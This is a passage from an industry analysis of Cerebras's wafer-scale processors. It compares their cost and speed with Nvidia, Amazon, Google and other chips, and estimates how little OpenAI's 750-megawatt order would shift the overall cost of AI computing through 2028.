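Nvidia claims a much larger improvement for coding agents. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the AgentX benchmark and found that, at 160 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports that the GB300 reached less than 180 tokens per second in this test and Rubin about 280. The ratio is so much higher than in MLPerf because the comparison uses a speed near the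 GB300's limit, where it can serve very few users.

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference TCO & Architecture Analysis* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early samples of Rubin delivered five times as much performance per dollar as the GB200 on DeepSeek R1. By the earlier cost estimates, wafers become cheaper than GB200s at about 200 tokens per second per user. If Rubin is five times as cost-effective as the GB200 at every speed, and its costs rise with speed in the same way, a CS-3 becomes cheaper than Rubin at about 600 tokens per second per user. A CS-4 that costs the same as a CS-3 but works twice as fast would become cheaper than Rubin at about 380.

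Both speeds are above the 280 tokens per second that Rubin reached on AgentX. Rubin could therefore be cheaper than wafers at every speed it can reach with conventional software, leaving wafers to compete for customers who want higher speeds. TileRT or Groq chips could also extend Nvidia's range into those speeds. The fivefold gain is an early result on one model, so the exact crossing points are uncertain.

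### Other chips

Amazon's Trainium3SR is one of the fastest rivals to wafer-scale processors on a large model. It generates up to 2,200 tokens per second on Ergo, more than twice Cerebras's 981 on Kimi K2.6, a model of similar size. These figures do not compare the hardware directly, because the models differ and Ergo runs only on Amazon's own service.

Google's TPUs are harder to compare. Patel and Singh list Ironwood, released in November 2025, as the seventh generation. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that neither Ironwood nor Cerebras's hardware appeared in the April 2026 round of MLPerf, so that round can't be used to compare them on the same models and time limits.

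SambaNova's SN40L chip uses three kinds of memory: SRAM for speed, HBM for more capacity, and a large pool of ordinary DRAM for models not in use. The chip can also be reconfigured to match the steps of a model, which avoids some of the delays that GPUs have between kernels. Holding a large model takes far fewer processors with this design than with wafers or LPX racks, but weights still take longer to read from HBM than from SRAM.

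The start-up Taalas goes further than any of these companies by building a model's weights permanently into the chip, so the processor does not have to fetch them from a separate memory. Willison (2026) reports that its first chip contains a version of Llama with 3-bit and 6-bit weights. He expects a long wait for each new model, because Taalas has to manufacture new chips for it. Such a chip could suit a company that plans to run one model for years, but the leading AI companies replace their models every few months.

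## How soon wafer-scale processors could affect the cost of AI

A better chip lowers the cost of AI only after its maker can build it in large numbers, find buildings with enough power, get models running on it and win customers. Cerebras has less trouble with chip supply than GPU makers do, but it is short of data center space, and its largest order is small compared with Nvidia's sales.

### Wafers and parts

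Filling OpenAI's order for 750 megawatts would take about 17,000 wafers with CS-4s or 30,000 with CS-3s. TSMC's largest factories can each process more than 100,000 wafers a month, so even 30,000 wafers would occupy one factory for about nine days. At $20,000 each, those 30,000 wafers would cost $600 million, a small part of an order worth more than $20 billion.

Cerebras also doesn't need several technologies that GPU makers struggle to get. In August 2026, it listed these as HBM, 3 nm manufacturing and CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting processors and HBM side by side on a shared base. The WSE-3 uses a 5 nm process, and Cerebras's Andrew Feldman said on that month's earnings call that 5 nm wafers are cheaper and less scarce. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a process from the same family, but its newer Rubin GPUs use 3 nm, which should leave more 5 nm capacity for others.

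The advantage is partial. Each CS-3's memory server needs ordinary DRAM, which has also become expensive, and pairing wafers with GPUs, as in the joint system with AMD, brings back the need for HBM.

Cerebras also buys all its wafers from TSMC. Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO* quotes an earlier filing in which the company said it had no long-term supply commitment from TSMC, which also serves much larger competitors. PolicyRisk lists the same weakness in the 2026 filing, along with the risk of a conflict over Taiwan. Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary* adds that the company orders nearly all its parts and manufacturing without guaranteed volumes. Cerebras announced in August that it had secured the wafers it needed to keep growing, but gave no quantities.

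If 5 nm wafers did run short, each one would provide more computing power if it were made into GPUs than into a wafer-scale processor. One wafer can hold enough chips for about 36 B200s. Even if half of those chips were defective, the rest would supply about 40 PFLOPS of dense 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 31 PFLOPS from a wafer in a CS-4.

### Assembling the machines

Cerebras has never built as many machines as OpenAI ordered. In its prospectus, it reports more than 100 exaflops (100,000 PFLOPS) of deployed computing power. At the advertised 125 PFLOPS per wafer, that equals about 800 CS-3s, so OpenAI's order is 20 to 40 times as large. Some of the deployed machines are older and slower, which would make the true number of machines higher. Xie and colleagues estimate that by 2028 Cerebras will have to ship about ten times as many servers as it has shipped in its whole history.

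The company plans to raise its manufacturing capacity in 2026 to more than ten times its level in the first half of 2025. It has added production lines at the contract manufacturers Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS.

Cerebras sold $140 million of hardware in the first half of 2025, according to its accounts. At about $760,000 per CS-3, the price its later margins imply, that is around 31 machines a month, so a tenfold increase would mean roughly 310. Both figures are underestimates because they leave out the machines Cerebras built for its own cloud. Delivering 17,000 CS-4 wafers during 2027 and 2028 would take about 700 a month, so the company probably needs the further expansion it plans for 2027.

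### Buildings and power

Cerebras has found it harder to find places for its machines than to make them. "Buildings are the limiting factor," Feldman said in June (Dina, 2026, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*). Cerebras has had to rent capacity from other companies in the meantime, which it expected to lower its core cloud margin by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of the year (Quartz, 2026).

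By August, Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of data center capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. The sites are in six places in the United States, several Canadian cities and provinces, and Finland, France and Norway. That capacity is 80% of what OpenAI alone has ordered, and Feldman said it was far less than Cerebras needed.

Serving is easier to house than training because operators can spread the machines across smaller sites, wherever power is available. Some buildings can't house the CS-3, however, because it needs nearly three times as much cooling water per kilowatt as Nvidia's racks. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to need about 1.5 to 1.7 liters a minute per kilowatt, which would let it use much the same cooling equipment as Nvidia's machines.

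Wafer-scale processors avoid HBM and advanced packaging, but this is less useful when data centers are in short supply. If an operator has spare power but too few GPUs, wafer-scale processors add to the world's supply of AI computing. If power is the limit, they use power that could have gone to GPUs, so they lower costs only if they do more useful work per megawatt than GPUs.

Feldman told analysts in November that long waits for GPUs gave Cerebras an opportunity to sell hardware, as Wheatley reports. Later that month, The Information described a surplus of Nvidia servers, which would reduce that opportunity if it lasted.

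### Software

Cerebras says its compiler runs standard models without changes to their code. In an example from Sacra, training a model with 175 billion weights took 565 lines of code on Cerebras machines and might take 20,000 lines on 4,000 GPUs. Serving a model commercially takes much more work than running it once, because engineers have to divide it among wafers, manage thousands of requests and keep the service reliable.

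OpenAI released a small model on wafers in February 2026, two months after signing its agreement with Cerebras, but its most capable model followed only in August. Leading AI companies replace their models every few months, so even a two-month delay takes up much of the period when customers most want a model. Feldman said serving OpenAI's models lets Cerebras see new designs early and plan its hardware and software around them, which could shorten later delays.

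### Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft

The largest cloud companies could bring wafer-scale processors to many more customers. Amazon was the first of them to sign with Cerebras, and it will install the machines in its own data centers because Cerebras is short of space. The service, announced in March 2026, is now due in the first quarter of 2027.

Sacra dates the Oracle deal to October 2026. Microsoft signed an agreement the same month, and EconoTimes reports that Cerebras expects revenue from it starting in the first quarter of 2027. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026).

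Wheatley points out that Cerebras's order backlog grew only from about $25 billion to $26 billion in the third quarter, which suggests that the new deals may be small. But the quarter ended in September, so that backlog would not include agreements signed in October. The backlog at the end of 2026 will be a better measure of the deals' size. As of August, the backlog contained nothing from Amazon.

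None of these companies depends on Cerebras. Amazon has its own fast system, Trainium3SR, and Microsoft is also buying large clusters from AMD (Morgan, 2026, *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*). They can offer wafer-scale processors to the customers who pay most for speed and run everything else on other hardware.

Cheaper production does not lower prices right away. While fast service is scarce, a seller can keep charging what customers will pay and take the savings as profit.

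### How large 750 megawatts is

OpenAI's order is huge for Cerebras but smaller than one AI data center already running. The table compares the order with other projects. Epoch AI estimated the figures for the world and for Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The figures for the planned Nvidia systems come from Nvidia.

| | Power |
|---|---|
| Cerebras capacity, running or due by the end of 2027 | over 600 MW |
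| OpenAI's order from Cerebras, through 2028 | 750 MW |
| Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in September 2026 | 946 MW |
| OpenAI's order if it uses its full option, by 2030 | 2,000 MW |
| Nvidia systems planned for OpenAI, announced in 2025 | at least 10,000 MW |
| All AI data centers at the end of 2025 | about 30,000 MW |

The 750 megawatts equal about 2.5% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. By 2028 the total will be much larger, so a better comparison is with all the hardware sold while Cerebras fills the order.

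Nvidia's data center revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025. At $46,000 per GPU, the price in a GB200 rack, that would buy about 1.1 million GPUs. At about 2 kilowatts each, they would use 2.2 gigawatts, roughly three times the power of OpenAI's whole order from Cerebras. They would also supply about 2.5 million PFLOPS of dense 16-bit arithmetic, five times as much as the wafers in that order.

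The share that wafers supply then depends on how fast Nvidia's sales grow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Nvidia's data center revenue grew 66% in the year to October 2025. The next table adds up quarterly sales from the start of 2026 to the end of 2028.

| Measure and assumption | Nvidia's sales, 2026–2028 | OpenAI's wafers, relative to those sales |
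|---|---|---|
| Power, if sales stay at the 2025 level | 27 GW | 2.8% |
| Power, if sales grow 66% a year | 67 GW | 1.1% |
| Arithmetic, if sales double every nine months | 180 million PFLOPS | 0.3% |

Other companies also sell AI chips, so the wafers' share of the whole market would be lower still. Cerebras will have other customers too, but even 2 gigawatts delivered by the end of 2028 would equal only about 3% of Nvidia's sales in the middle row.

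Arithmetic throughput understates what wafers can do in decode. Power is a fairer measure of their share of new AI hardware, because OpenAI appears to pay about as much per megawatt for wafers as for GPUs. By that measure, wafers would make up roughly 1% to 3% of new hardware through 2028. If they halved the cost of the work they did, the average cost of AI computing would fall by about 0.5% to 1.5%. The effect on fast services could be much larger, because wafers would supply a bigger share of that market.

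### What a chip twice as good would add

Suppose a new chip does twice as much work per dollar as today's chips, and every buyer switches to it at once. The computing power sold that quarter would double. On the trend Epoch AI found, the industry would have reached that level nine months later anyway. If the trend then continues, the industry will stay nine months ahead of where it would have been.

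If buyers spend only part of their money on the new chip, the gain is smaller:

time gained = 9 months × log₂(1 + share of spending on the new chip)

| Share of spending | Extra computing power | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4 days |
| 3% | 3% | 12 days |
| 10% | 10% | 5 weeks |
| 25% | 25% | 3 months |
| 100% | 100% | 9 months |

At the 1% to 3% that wafers might reach by 2028, a twofold advantage would move the industry ahead by less than two weeks.

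The comparison looks better for the new chip if it is based on the cost of computing rather than the amount sold, because part of the growth in computing power comes from companies spending more. If total computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and spending grows 66%, as Nvidia's data center revenue did, each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing every year. At that rate, the computing a dollar buys doubles in about 20 months. A chip that was twice as cost-effective for all AI work would therefore be a large advance, but wafers have shown such an advantage only at high speeds per user.

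### How long Google's and Amazon's chips took

Google and Amazon have done more than anyone else to reduce the industry's dependence on Nvidia. Google began using its TPUs in its data centers in 2015 and renting them to customers in 2018. In October 2025, ten years after the first TPU, Anthropic agreed to use up to one million of them.

Amazon announced Trainium in December 2020 and made it available to customers in October 2022. Three years later, it was running a cluster of nearly 500,000 second-generation Trainium chips for Anthropic.

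Even so, Nvidia's chips made up more than 60% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. Google's TPU, after ten years, and Amazon's Trainium, after five, made up most of the rest.

Both companies also had advantages that Cerebras lacks. They own data centers, can pay for several generations of chips, and can run their own services on those chips while outside customers decide whether to use them. Google could improve the TPU for years without any outside customers. Cerebras introduced its first wafer in 2019 and got its first very large order from a leading AI company in December 2025, so it has not been unusually slow.

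OpenAI's commitment gives Cerebras a guaranteed buyer, which could help it grow faster than Trainium did at first. But Cerebras would have to grow much faster than the rest of the industry for several years to reach even a 10% share.

### Lower prices for Nvidia's chips

Wafer-scale processors could also make AI cheaper by forcing Nvidia to lower its prices. Nvidia's data center sales were running at about $205 billion a year in late 2025. A 10% price cut would have saved its customers about $20 billion a year, seven times the revenue that Cerebras expects in 2027. Nvidia could afford such a cut because its gross margin is high.

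Competition may let a large customer pay less for Nvidia systems even before it installs an alternative. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia systems because it could threaten to buy TPUs, although it had not yet used any.

Wafer-scale processors give customers less leverage over Nvidia's prices than TPUs do. A TPU can do most of the work that a GPU does, including training, so a customer can threaten to move almost everything. Wafer-scale processors compete mainly for fast decode, and Cerebras doesn't have enough data centers to take over a large part of any customer's work. Nvidia also has little reason to cut prices while customers are waiting for its GPUs.

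So far, Nvidia has responded to fast SRAM-based chips mainly by adding to its own products. It licensed Groq's technology and began selling Groq chips alongside its GPUs. Peddie reported that in December 2026 it also joined AMD and Amazon in agreeing to pair its hardware with Cerebras's wafers. These steps give buyers more choice at high speeds, but they let Nvidia keep earning money from customers who want more speed than GPUs can provide.

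If Nvidia cut its prices, customers would pay less for AI, but GPUs would stay cheaper than wafers up to a higher speed per user. Wafers could therefore help lower the cost of AI while Cerebras gained little.

### Other wafer-sized designs

Several organizations have worked on processors as large as a wafer, but most assemble them from separate chips, which lets the manufacturer test each chip first and leave out the bad ones.

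Tesla introduced the best-known example, Dojo, in 2021 to train its driving software. Each Dojo tile joined 25 large chips on a wafer-sized base made by TSMC. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, and chief executive Elon Musk called the planned second version an evolutionary dead end. In January 2026 he announced that work on a third version would resume. Tesla built Dojo for its own use, so it has had no direct effect on what other companies pay for AI.

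TSMC offers the same kind of packaging to other customers under the name System-on-Wafer. A newer version, SoW-X, can place HBM beside the processors, and TSMC originally planned to begin volume production in 2027. SoW-X would give a wafer-sized system far more memory, overcoming the main weakness of Cerebras's design. But companies building these systems would need HBM and advanced packaging, so they would face the same shortages as GPU makers. Nvidia or any other large chip designer could use SoW-X, which makes it a possible long-term rival to Cerebras.

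Chinese researchers have another reason to try large designs. US export controls limit their access to the newest manufacturing processes, and joining many chips made with older processes is one way to get more computing power. In 2023, a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a 256-core processor built from 16 small chips on a 22 nm process, and proposed extending the design to 1,600 cores on a whole wafer. That is far fewer than the WSE-3's 900,000 cores, although each of its cores is more complex. Research continues, including the WATOS study's simulation of a wafer with its own DRAM, but no Chinese wafer-sized processor appears to have reached large-scale commercial use by late 2026.

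### Forecasts

Cerebras makes the most optimistic predictions, and it has machines and shares to sell. On the August call, Feldman described demand for fast inference as unlimited. He expects a new system every year, each twice as fast as the last, with the CS-5 arriving in the second half of 2027. He also promised more than 20 times the throughput within 18 months. If the CS-4 and CS-5 each double throughput, and adding GPUs brings the fivefold gain that Cerebras claims, the total would be 20 times. If that is how the company reached the number, much of the gain would come from hardware that other companies make.

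The company expects its revenue to triple in 2027, to about $2.85 billion. Analysts surveyed by LSEG forecast slightly more, $2.92 billion, according to EconoTimes. Under the higher estimates, OpenAI pays $6.7 million to $10.9 million a year per megawatt. At those rates, $2.85 billion would require an average of 260 to 425 megawatts in operation throughout 2027, though hardware sales would reduce that requirement. The company could therefore reach its target with 600 megawatts by the end of the year, but only if many of the sites open well before then.

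In its prospectus, Cerebras cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the market for training hardware and the part of inference it can serve will grow from $251 billion in 2025 to $672 billion in 2029. A 5% share of the 2029 market would be about $34 billion in revenue, 12 times Cerebras's target for 2027.

Investors have become more cautious. International Business Times reports that Cerebras's shares rose to about $115 after the November results, still 38% below the $185 that buyers paid in the May offering.

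Xie and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells research to investors and technology companies, admit that they used to dislike SRAM-based machines. They now expect Cerebras's revenue to rise sharply, mainly because of OpenAI, but doubt that wafers can serve the largest models with long contexts cheaply. In May they predicted that a model with 120 billion weights would match GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, in less than a year. At 4 bits per weight, such a model would need only two wafers, not counting KV caches. Progress in small models could therefore lower the cost of fast AI sooner than Cerebras's next wafers do, though small models would also be cheaper to run on GPUs.

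Jensen Huang has suggested that Groq chips could make up a quarter of an installation. That split would suit Nvidia, which sells both those chips and the GPUs that would make up the rest, but it gives a rough upper limit for the market share that SRAM-based machines, including wafers, might take. If they took a quarter of all spending and did twice as much work per dollar as GPUs, the industry would be about three months ahead of its current trend.
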